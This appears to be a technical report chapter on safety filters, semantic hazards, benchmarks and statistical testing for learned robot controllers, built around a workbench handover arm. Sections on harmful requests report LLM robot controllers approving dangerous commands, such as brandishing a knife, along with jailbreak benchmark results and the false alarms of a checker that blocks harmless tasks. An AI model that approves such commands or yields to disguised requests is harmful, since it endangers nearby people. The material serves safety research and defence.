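The drawback is that the arm goes from full speed to hard braking at a single threshold. If the logic returns control as soon as the arm has slowed, the model may speed the arm up again, making it lurch. Requiring a larger distance before returning control prevents this but makes the task take longer. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested a switching filter on a real robot handling a bag that could spill. Without a filter, the robot always lifted the bag and spilled it. The switching filter allowed the least lifting, but also very little movement along the table.

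### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the limit. For the handover arm, h can be the distance to the person minus 0.5 m. The filter then enforces the barrier condition

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where α is a gain chosen by the designer. The condition allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. At zero it may not shrink at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe as long as the condition holds.

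Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter chooses the one closest to what the controller wanted. In the form that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, use, it solves

minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where u_cmd is the controller's command and u is the command the arm receives. A command that already satisfies the condition passes through unchanged.

Suppose the arm is 1.2 m from the person, the gain is 1 per second, and the model commands an approach at 1.0 m/s. Then h is 0.7 m. If the person stands still, h shrinks at the arm's own speed, so the condition becomes u ≤ 0.7 and the filter reduces the command to 0.7 m/s. One second later the distance is 0.76 m and the limit is 0.26 m/s. If the person moves, their speed counts too:

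| Person's movement | Highest approach speed allowed | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the arm at 0.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s | Approaches at 1.0 m/s, as commanded |
| None | 0.7 m/s | Approaches at 0.7 m/s |
| Towards the arm at 0.7 m/s | 0 | Stands still |
| Towards the arm at 1.6 m/s | −0.9 m/s | Has to retreat at 0.9 m/s |

The retreat in the last row may be impossible. An arm that needs 0.3 s to brake from 1.0 m/s would need almost 0.6 s to reverse to 0.9 m/s, and there may be a wall or another worker behind it. If it only brakes, after the usual 0.1 s reaction time, it stops 0.31 m from the person instead of 0.5 m. The guarantee therefore depends on correct models of the person, the sensing and the braking. For example, a sensor that places a motionless person 0.2 m too far away would make the filter allow 0.7 m/s when the true limit is 0.5 m/s.

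A higher gain α lets the arm work faster at close range but requires harder braking, because an arm following the limit has to decelerate at α times its speed. At 1.0 m/s, a gain of 1 requires 1 m/s², and the handover arm can manage about 3.3 m/s². A gain of 10, the value Hu and colleagues use, would require 10 m/s². The designer of a fast arm therefore can't make the filter less cautious just by raising the gain.

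### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the states from which harm can no longer be avoided. In this example, harm means that the arm is still moving when the person is less than 0.5 m away. If the person may start walking at 1.6 m/s at any moment, an arm approaching at 1.0 m/s cannot stop in time from any distance below 1.39 m. At 0.5 m/s, the boundary is 0.99 m. This calculation is the separation formula without the allowances for intrusion and measurement error.

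The arm in the last row of the table was 1.2 m from the person and moving at 1.0 m/s, so it was already past that boundary. At 0.7 m/s, it would have stopped 0.56 m from the person, just outside the 0.5 m limit. A designer can build the barrier from this boundary instead of from distance alone, so that the filter slows the arm while an ordinary stop is still enough.

Nobody can generally compute these sets exactly for a jointed arm and a moving person. Practical filters use sets that are slightly too large and work forwards from the present. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built one, which they call a shield, for a controller trained by trial and error. The controller chooses new target joint angles every 200 milliseconds. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield goes through these steps:

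1. It plans one short step towards the target, followed by braking to a full stop along the same path.
2. It encloses all the space the arm would sweep in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends.
3. It does the same for all the space the person could reach before the arm stops, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
4. If no capsules overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

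The arm starts at rest, and the filter allows each step only if it has checked that the arm can then stop safely, so a safe stop is always available. The proof holds for any learned controller, including a badly trained or random one.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a recorded movement of a person walking to a table and using a wrench. The arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. It reached its target about 65% of the time in both cases. In about 10% of the shielded episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm, which the shield isn't designed to prevent. The test varied the person's starting position and timing but used only this one recorded movement.

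### How much work the arm still gets done

A filter that assumes the worst at every moment can leave the arm with little time to work. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* measures this cost. The team recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and replayed the recordings against several safety rules. The table gives the share of its path that a blunt-tipped arm completed, compared with an arm under no restriction:

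| Rule | Path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Reachability, no contact with a moving arm | 59.2% |
| Reachability, contact allowed at an energy safe for clamping | 82.3% |
| Reachability, with the clamping limit only where clamping is possible | 92.6% |

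Better calculation alone raises the figure from 6.8% to 59.2% without allowing any contact while the arm moves. The rest of the gain comes from the last two rules, which weaken the requirement by letting the arm touch people gently. Over-caution therefore results partly from crude filters and partly from forbidding contact.

The last rule rules out clamping when the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the body part, or when the arm is moving away from the table. This matters most for sharp tools, because the limit for an edge against a hand is 0.02 J if the hand could be clamped and 0.375 J if it can move away. For the handover arm, with an effective mass of 15 kg, these energies correspond to speeds of about 0.05 and 0.22 m/s.

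The results held on a real arm with a person working beside it. The arm completed 93.7% of its path under the last rule and 55.9% under the no-contact rule. In separate clamping tests, no measured force exceeded its limit. However, the team entered the position of the body part by hand, so these tests checked the arm's speed control but not its sensing. The method also assumes that people don't move into the arm in a way that makes the contact worse, which a worker reaching quickly for a part could do.

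*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) used the same framework to check the motions of a factory robot with a learned controller. In the zone where the robot slows down, its energy peaked at 0.295 J, below the limit for a blunt blow to a hand that can move away. The limit would be much lower for a hand clamped against an edge.

### Braking or swerving

A filter can also make a learned controller worse at its task. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, put a reachability filter around controllers that had learned from human demonstrations. One was a small vision-language-action model. They ran each combination 30 times on a real arm:

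| Task | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time outside safety limits without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks while a person takes others | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a person's hand | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| The same, with the vision-language-action model | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Bringing food on a fork to a mouth | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With the filter, the arm never exceeded the limits. Exceeding them means that the arm was moving too fast for the contact that could have occurred, not that it hit someone. The feeding trials counted in the results used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, though the team also demonstrated the task with a real person.

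Success hardly changed because this filter only slows the arm along the controller's chosen path. The controllers received camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm did not make their inputs unusual. A barrier filter can push the arm sideways, into positions absent from the demonstrations. When Römer and colleagues tried one on the sorting task, success was 43%, compared with 80% for braking. The arm often failed to recover after swerving.

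But an arm that can only brake may get stuck. If someone leaves a bottle in its path, it will wait until somebody moves the bottle. A person may also stay in the way for a long time. About a quarter of Thumm and Althoff's shielded episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the route to the target.

Braking is probably the better default for the handover arm, because the worker will usually move and a stationary arm is easy to predict. Training the controller with the filter in place can reduce the time the arm spends waiting. In a second experiment by Thumm and Althoff, where the person always blocked the shortest route, the controller trained with the filter learned to go around them. The controller trained without it didn't, and still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training. A model trained only on demonstrations can't learn detours this way, so the employer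 may have to collect new demonstrations that include them.

### When the filter has the wrong information

Barrier filters around larger vision-language-action models have so far mainly protected objects. In Hu and colleagues' system, a second model identifies the obstacle to avoid, and cameras measure its shape. Software encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids, and the barrier keeps the two apart. In simulation, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9%. It also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm knocked over fewer objects that then blocked its path.

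Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoid encloses all of it, yet 31% of episodes still included a collision. To remove measurement errors, the software discards the outermost 20% of the measured points, which can leave part of a real object outside the ellipsoid. The rest of the arm has no protection. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to the unprotected parts of the arm and to perception, not to the control logic.

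*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Its filter guards the gripper, wrist and forearm and follows the obstacle as it moves. Across six simulated conditions, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes, where a collision meant displacing an obstacle by more than 1 mm. In the condition where the obstacle slid 300 mm away, the rate was 22.4%. Giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and movement lowered that rate only to 18.4%, so most of those collisions had other causes. The filter holds each command for 50 milliseconds, approximates how the forearm will move, and leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded.

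It also has no safe response when no command can satisfy all the constraints, and sends the model's original command to the arm. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) instead lets the solver violate the barrier condition with a penalty. Either choice keeps the arm working but can remove the protection when it is needed most. Near people, the filter should brake instead, as Thumm and Althoff's shield does.

On a small real arm, Agarwal's filter reduced contact with the obstacle from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. These results are encouraging for bottles and boxes but are weak evidence of safety around people. The simulated obstacles moved at 50 mm/s, and a walking person moves 32 times as fast. The filter updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second, and a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 0.40 m between updates.

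The usual remedy for poor position estimates is to add a margin. Reachability filters do this by enlarging the person's capsules to cover the largest measurement error and delay. This works if the error has a limit. A margin can cover a 5 cm position error, but not a worker the detector has missed, because there is then no capsule to enlarge.

A filter that people rely on for protection is a safety function, so its sensors and computer also need to meet the required performance level. The filter's proofs cover geometry and timing but not hardware failures. As with a learned detector, it is safer to keep the certified scanner's protective stop as a backup. The filter may still prevent many full stops by slowing the arm early.

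### Stopping with a full container

All these filters need a safe last resort, which for a fixed arm is normally to stop. A legged robot may not have a safe last resort, and even a fixed arm can cause harm by stopping if it is carrying hot coffee or a chemical in an open container.

*Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) presents a stop for this case. The controller models the liquid as a swinging pendulum and recalculates the braking motion 20 times a second, with a target of keeping the surface within 5 degrees of its resting angle in the container. This appears to be the spilled-water test that Tsai and colleagues cite, though their figures differ slightly. On a real arm holding a container with 60 mm of water, the gentler stop took 0.99 s, compared with 0.72 s without the liquid model. From another point in the motion,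 the stop took about 0.7 s with or without the model, and the model still reduced the tilt from 8.9 to 5.7 degrees.

The gentler stop can be slower, and the filter has to allow for that. A walking person covers another 0.43 m in an extra 0.27 s. Hynninen and Kyrki also let the arm move in any direction while it stops, possibly towards the person, so a filter for shared spaces would have to check that movement too.

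If someone appears too close for a gentle stop, the robot must risk either hitting them or spilling what it is carrying. Tsai and colleagues would have it put avoiding the person ahead of limiting the spill. That is sensible for water, but less clearly so for a strong acid. An employer who decides what the arm carries can avoid most of the problem by putting a lid on the container.

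## Robots that take instructions in language

A safety filter can keep the handover arm slow enough and far enough from the worker, whatever the learned model commands, but it cannot check whether the arm should be doing the task. This starts to matter when the worker can ask for anything in ordinary words instead of pressing one of three buttons.

### A list of skills or direct motion

In one design, the language model only plans. Engineers build a library of skills, such as picking up an object or moving to a place, and test each one. The language model arranges these skills into a sequence. In an example from Kim and colleagues, "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" becomes a series of calls to such skills. At the bench, the plan might be to pick up the small bracket, move to the handover point, wait for a pull and open the gripper.

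In the other design, a vision-language-action model outputs the motion itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: an image encoder that turns camera pictures into numbers, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder that produces the motion commands. Developers first train the image and language parts on material from the web, then train the model to imitate demonstrations, often recorded while a person steered a robot. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Imitation does not teach the model when to refuse an instruction unless the training data include examples of refusing.

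The two designs give an engineer different things to check:

| When | Language model with a skill list | Vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Speed, force and path of each skill | Results on a sample of tasks |
| Before the arm moves | The whole plan, step by step | Only the instruction and the camera image |
| While the arm moves | Distance, speed and force, and whether each step matches the plan | Distance, speed and force |
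| To rule out an action | Remove the skill or forbid the combination | Train the model against it, or block it from outside |

Testing every skill does not test every plan. With 30 objects and 10 places, the skill "put the object in the place" has 300 versions, and a plan that uses it twice has 90,000. An engineer can still read through the 300 and forbid those that make no sense. However, the arm cannot do anything outside its list, such as untangling two parts that have hooked together.

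Some newer systems combine the designs. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the task and calls a vision-language-action model to carry out the motion. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that developers declare such models, or functions such as navigation, as tools the planner can call. An engineer can log and block each call, but the motion within a call is as hard to review as before.

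A readable plan can also mislead. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips and then crushes it. They also warn that a planner and a controller can each work properly and still cause harm together if they differ on timing or on what a command refers to.

### Hazards that pass every distance and force limit

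Suppose the bench has a hot plate for warming metal rings, and the worker asks the arm to put a spray can on "the flat metal thing". The arm moves at 0.1 m/s, nobody stands within 2 m, and the gripper holds the can gently. The motion stays within every distance, speed and force limit in the cell, but the can may burst a few minutes later. This is a **semantic hazard**, a danger that depends on what things are or mean, not just on geometry.

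Sinha and colleagues list others: serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, or leaving a blanket on a space heater. A request can also carry unspoken conditions. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach and ammonia.

For physical hazards, an engineer can define a set of unsafe states, such as "gripper closer than 0.5 m and still moving", and keep the robot out of it. Nobody can write down the full set for semantic hazards, which involve everyday items such as blankets, blueberries and cleaning products. Sinha and colleagues see no sharp boundary between the two kinds, but semantic hazards depend more on context and tend to cause harm later. This delay weakens the usual protection because the arm may already have stopped by the time harm occurs, for example when a can bursts.

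### The same motion with a different object

A robot that fails to put a phone on a stove may have recognised the danger, or it may have dropped the phone. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by pairing a harmless task with a hazardous one that needs nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. The benchmark has 51 hazardous scenarios in seven categories, and the main tests used ten pairs.

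One study trained four vision-language-action models on 1,000 harmless demonstrations, then gave them both harmless and dangerous requests. The models got better at both kinds of task as training went on. In simulation, the most capable model, π0, completed 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. It reached the point where harm was about to happen in 61% of the dangerous episodes, so many of its failures were due to poor execution rather than refusal.

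Chen and colleagues repeated the test with π0 on a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby. The figures are the percentage of trials in which the arm finished the task:

| Task | Harmless version | Dangerous version | Dangerous version after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89 | 82 | 0 |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33 | 25 | 1 |
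| Throwing away a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 0 |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 1 |
| Throwing away valuables | 42 | 41 | 0 |
| **Average** | **46.0** | **39.6** | **0.4** |

Chen and colleagues call the rise in dangerous completions "hazard amplification". Part of the rise occurs because a more skilful robot completes more tasks of every kind. The small gap between 46.0% and 39.6% is more worrying, because it suggests that the danger hardly influenced what the arm did.

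Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is that training on actions suppresses or bypasses what a model learned from the web. When they showed similar scenes to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, it recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because a different model moved the arm.

### Google DeepMind's safety benchmarks

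Google DeepMind has mostly tested models by asking them questions about safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large set of questions in pictures and text about whether an action is safe. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) scored models by how often their yes-or-no answers matched human judgements, and an ordinary Gemini model did about as well as the version trained for robots. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that the second edition, ASIMOV-2.0, covers more scenarios from real injury records and adds generated videos and tasks with physical constraints.

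*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that models performed differently on text than on other kinds of input. This matters because a robot has to recognise a hot cup near a child from its cameras, not from a written description. The paper's claim that closing such gaps will enable AI systems to meet standards such as ISO 13849 is too optimistic. At one request a minute, a model that judged 99.9% of requests correctly would still make a mistake about once every 17 hours, far more often than performance level d allows. The standard also sets hardware and development requirements that no set of questions can test.

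The newer benchmarks test behaviour more directly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planner refuses unsafe calls to the motion model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes once the area is clear. This is useful as an extra layer, but automatic resumption also injured the worker who wiped a sensor clean in the OSHA case. Google DeepMind says on its page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop when people enter the work area is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

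Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November 2026. To avoid hazards, it checks its reasoning while it acts. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. These gains are relative, so the resulting completion rate depends on the starting rate. A 43% gain takes a robot from 50% to about 72%, or from 65% to 93%.

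Google DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether disguised requests can get a robot to do something dangerous. Infobae gives a score of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, and 82% for ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which draws on Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5% on 1,500 prompts. The two outlets may be quoting different measures. By UA.News' figures, the number of prompts that succeeded fell from about 400 to 18 in under four months.

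Other tests have produced much worse results. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that the testing group Robocurve found that robots exceeded its accepted level of risk in 27% of tests. One task required a robot to put a can of something flammable on a hob, similar to the example of the spray can at the bench.

### Harmful requests and discrimination

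The person giving the instruction may also mean harm. In 2025 Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues tested popular language models as robot controllers, using prompts that asked, openly or by implication, for physical harm, abuse or unlawful acts (Lindahl, 2025, Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute). According to PsyPost's *LLM powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior*, every model approved at least one command that could cause severe harm, and the approved tasks included brandishing a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

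The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. A robot could do this slowly and without touching the person, so a force limit would not prevent it. People who depend on these aids compare losing one to having a limb broken.

Hundt stresses that discrimination and physical danger can occur together, and that many steps can separate an action from its consequence. For example, a care robot that fetches a walking frame promptly for some residents and slowly for others might cause a fall without making any dangerous movement. A safety filter checks commands one at a time, so it would not detect this problem.

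The study tested which commands the models accepted, not how often a real robot carried them out, and models have changed since. The result is still a good reason to test every new model with such requests before connecting it to a robot. In King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, Azeem goes further and says that AI directing robots around vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug. Hostile inputs can defeat a model's refusals, so good behaviour on plainly worded requests is not enough.

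### Refusal training and a second model

The most direct defence is to train the model to avoid harm. Chen and colleagues generated demonstrations in which the arm starts towards the object and then returns to its resting position, and mixed them with an equal share of ordinary demonstrations. Training on this mix cut dangerous completions on the real arm from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%.

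However, the refusals came from the same scenarios as the tests, so they show little about how the model would handle a hazard missing from the training data. In simulation, π0 still completed 4% of the dangerous tasks after this training. The failures were concentrated in pairs of tasks that look or sound alike, such as handing different things to a baby. The model had probably learned partly to recognise certain objects and phrases rather than the danger itself.

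Developers can also write a list of rules and have a second model check each action against it. Google DeepMind calls such a list a robot constitution. The company had models generate constitutions from data and amend them automatically, which brought the verdicts closer to human judgement. Anyone can read and correct a written rule, but the second model still has to apply it correctly to the scene.

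In HazardArena, the second model checked the instruction and the camera image, and could replace the arm's next action with a command to hold still. It caught 77% of the dangerous tasks, averaged over the seven categories. It caught 93% of the dangers to people and 73% of the chemical dangers, but missed every case in which the arm damaged or threw away someone's property. Such cases can be hard to distinguish from harmless ones by sight, since a ring dropping into a bin looks much like rubbish dropping into a bin.

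It also stopped 10% of the harmless tasks. At one request a minute, that would be six needless refusals an hour, and the worker would soon try to switch the check off. When given only the text of the request, the model caught a larger share of the dangers but also raised more false alarms.

### Rules in temporal logic

Some rules are about order. Suppose the arm may not lift a solvent bottle until it has checked the lid. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express this in two ways:

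(not lift_bottle) until lid_checked

always (lid_open → not lift_bottle)

Before each step of a plan, a small program checks which conditions currently hold and rejects the step if it would break a rule. Under the first rule, it would reject a plan that starts by lifting the bottle. The planner could then propose checking the lid first, which the program would accept. Unlike a second model, the program always gives the same result for the same inputs.

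The first rule permanently stops applying once the arm has checked the lid, even if the worker opens the bottle again an hour later. The second keeps applying, but it permits lifting whenever the system has no record of an open lid. An engineer might need both rules and would also have to decide how long a check remains valid.

Tsai and colleagues describe Safety Chip, which checks a robot's steps against safety rules while the robot acts and rejects unsafe ones. It relies on correct information about the scene, so if the camera system misidentifies a loose lid as closed, Safety Chip can allow a step that breaks a rule.

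RoboGuard is another guardrail that sits between the language model and the robot. Sinha and colleagues cite it as a way to intercept hostile prompts before they influence what the robot does. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* that planning-level guardrails typically start from a model of the objects in the scene and check a sequence of separate actions. This suits a planner that picks from a list of skills. But a vision-language-action model produces a stream of small motions, and something would first have to recognise that a particular stream amounts to "lifting the bottle".

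### Turning the scene into motion limits

A semantic filter avoids that problem by converting meaning into geometric limits on motion. Tsai and colleagues describe tests on a Franka arm in which the filter restricted motion differently when the arm carried a dry sponge than when it carried a cup of water. In a kitchen, it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. These tests show that one filter can classify the same path as safe or unsafe depending on the load, but they don't measure how often it would make errors with unfamiliar loads.

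CORE, the system that Ravichandran and colleagues built, does this for moving robots without anyone supplying the rules beforehand. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and names the safe and unsafe regions with four terms: on, near, around and between. A wet-floor sign gives "around the sign", and a row of traffic cones gives "between the cones".
2. A second network finds the named things in the image and marks their pixels.
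3. Depth measurements place the pixels on a floor map with 20 cm cells. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the observations that fall in it are safe.
4. A barrier function keeps the robot inside the safe area.

CORE's 30 trials on a four-legged robot were split evenly between safe routes, which the robot should complete, and unsafe routes, which it should refuse even though no physical obstacle blocked them. CORE was right in 13 of the 15 trials of each kind. Only one of its four errors came from the rule itself being overcautious. A filter that only avoided obstacles let the robot complete all the safe routes but prevented none of the unsafe ones.

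In simulation, CORE stopped 93% of the unsafe routes, compared with 17% when a language model wrote the rules in advance without seeing the site. This supports the idea that the robot has to look at its surroundings. The choice of model also mattered. On 100 test images, the best model identified the unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time, while another never produced an answer in a usable format.

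The best model took 4.1 seconds per image on average. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers about 2 m in that time, so CORE has to recognise a forbidden area well before the robot reaches it. That is feasible for a row of cones, but CORE is far too slow to react to a person who steps into the robot's path.

Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a guarantee that the robot will complete at least 90% of its trips without entering an unsafe area. The guarantee depends on an estimate of how likely the system is to detect an unsafe area at each distance, and it assumes that the robot starts with 4 m of safe space around it. If each trip took a minute, the guarantee would allow up to six violations an hour. Many of those would hurt nobody, but a protective stop is expected to be far more reliable than that.

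### Asking when unsure

If a worker says "pass me the bracket" and there are two, a robot arm could ask which one. Deciding when to ask is difficult because a language model's stated confidence may be wrong. Conformal prediction instead uses past results to set the threshold for asking. Allen Ren and colleagues applied it to language-model planners in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023).

Suppose the employer collects 99 past requests along with the right action for each, and wants the right action to be among the candidates at least 90% of the time. For each request, the engineer takes the probability p that the model gave to the right action and calculates the error 1 − p. The engineer sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes number 90, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 0.75, the arm keeps every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.25:

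| Request | Small bracket | Large bracket | Clamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pass me the bracket" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Two candidates, so the arm asks |
| "Pass me the small bracket" | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | One candidate, so the arm acts |

An overconfident model makes larger errors on the past requests, which lowers the threshold and makes the arm ask more often. The 90% figure therefore holds even if the model's probabilities are badly off, as long as new requests come from the same mix as the old ones. A new product line or a new worker with different habits can break that condition. Sinha and colleagues add that it is hard even to define what counts as unfamiliar for models trained on much of the internet.

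The 90% is also an average, so if one request in 50 involves a chemical, the method could be wrong about every one of those and still be right 90% of the time overall. The method also measures doubt about what the worker wants, not danger. If a worker said "Put the spray can on the hot plate", the arm would have no reason to ask, because the instruction is clear even though following it is dangerous.

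Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that asks questions too often overwhelms people and causes delays. A worker who gets a question every few minutes may start saying yes without listening. The arm also needs a safe way to wait for an answer, especially if it is holding something hot.

### Safety inside or outside the model

Kim and colleagues argue that robots built on such models need more than one kind of separate guardrail. A distance filter cannot recognise that handing over a knife is dangerous, and a model that can recognise it is too slow to prevent a collision. They propose one gate that screens plans and sends back any that are unsafe, and another that checks the motor commands. At the bench, the first would reject the plan to put the spray can on the hot plate, and the second would slow the arm near the worker.

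The opposing view is that the model itself should be trained to be safe. Training has made chatbots behave much better, and a robot that does not attempt dangerous actions needs to be stopped less often. Kim and colleagues reply that if training is the only safeguard, nothing stops the motors when it fails.

HazardArena provides some good evidence for training. Refusal training nearly eliminated dangerous completions on the real arm, while the separate checking model missed almost a quarter of the dangers in its own test. Using both should help, but less than their error rates suggest. If their errors were independent, a trained model that completes 4% of dangerous tasks and a checker that misses 23% would together allow about 0.9%, but the checker never caught property hazards, so adding it would not help with those.

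The argument for separate guardrails does not fully cover semantic hazards. A small verified program can enforce limits on distance, speed and force, but a guardrail against semantic hazards is usually another learned model with blind spots of its own. Such guardrails may need to cover safety as broadly as the robot's range of tasks, which Sinha and colleagues call an open challenge. They treat guardrails as a final layer that complements safe design, and want developers to consider safety from the choice of training data onwards, with data that includes examples of failures and rare events.

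The employer at the bench can avoid much of this dispute with the skill list. With 30 objects and 10 places, someone can go through all 300 combinations in an afternoon and allow only the ones the job needs. The arm is then not allowed to put a spray can on the hot plate, whether the worker asks by mistake, as a joke or with bad intent. It still has to identify the can correctly, so the employer might also keep spray cans out of its reach. The maker of a household robot cannot write such a list without giving up most of what the robot is for, and has to rely on training and learned guardrails for the rest.

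## Testing a learned robot and reading the results

The case for a learned component depends mostly on testing. Suppose the employer tests the learned person detector above the bench by having people walk up to the handover arm 300 times, and the detector finds them every time. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What 300 clean trials prove

If the detector misses a fraction p of approaches, and the approaches are independent, the chance of n clean approaches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

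(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean approaches it gives 3 ÷ 300, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 1%. The first row below uses the exact formula, because the approximation is poor for small n:

| Clean approaches | Highest miss rate still plausible |
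|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60 million | 1 in 20 million |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means a run with no misses would have at most a 5% chance if the detector's true miss rate were above the limit. A detector that misses one approach in 100 will therefore pass the 300-approach test about once in 20 attempts. The 95% is not the probability that the detector's miss rate is below the limit. A single miss raises the limit from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the tester would need about 470 approaches in total to support the same 1% claim.

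The weakest assumption is often that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that shared setups, operators and continuous operation can make robot trials correlated. Suppose ten workers each approach the arm 30 times, and the detector either finds a given worker every time or misses them every time. The test then contains ten independent trials instead of 300, and the limit is 26%.

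The tester also needs an independent record of who was at the bench, such as the scanner's log or video that a person has reviewed, because most misses there hurt nobody and could go unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

### 342 years for one arm

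The detector would have to run for about 3 million hours without a dangerous miss before testing could show that it meets the level d limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. That would take one arm 342 years of nonstop running, or 1,000 arms about four months. If people approach 20 times an hour, a third of the rate assumed for the bench so far, the limit allows one miss in 20 million approaches. Showing that the detector meets it would then take about 60 million approaches, 200,000 times as many as the 300 in the test.

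This calculation uses a hardware failure rate as a benchmark for perception errors. ISO 13849 does not give a permitted miss rate for a detector, and the two kinds of failure differ because a welded contactor stays welded until someone replaces it, while a detector may miss one person and detect the next. The calculation still gives a rough idea of how much evidence a detector would need if it alone triggered the stop.

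Testers can at least skip the time when nobody is near the robot, since a detector can only miss people who are present. With one approach every six seconds, 60 million approaches would take about 11 years instead of 342. But the approaches would have to vary as much as they do in real use, and nobody is likely to arrange that many before delivery.

### Choosing harder tests

Random approaches mostly test easy cases. If workers kneel in 1% of approaches, a random sample of 300 will include only about three kneeling workers, and three clean trials are compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%. With 300 clean kneeling trials instead, the tester could put that rate below 1%, so kneeling would add at most about one miss in 10,000 approaches overall. This method is valid only if the list of scenarios includes everything that happens at the bench and the tester knows how common each scenario is.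 *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites an argument by Zhao and colleagues that scenario tests of self-driving cars need a stronger statistical basis for deciding when to stop and how much risk remains.

Testers can also search for failures, for example by varying light, clothing and posture until the detector misses someone. Each miss reveals a weakness for the developers to fix. However, the share of misses in such a search does not measure how often the detector would fail in normal use, because the testers chose the hard cases.

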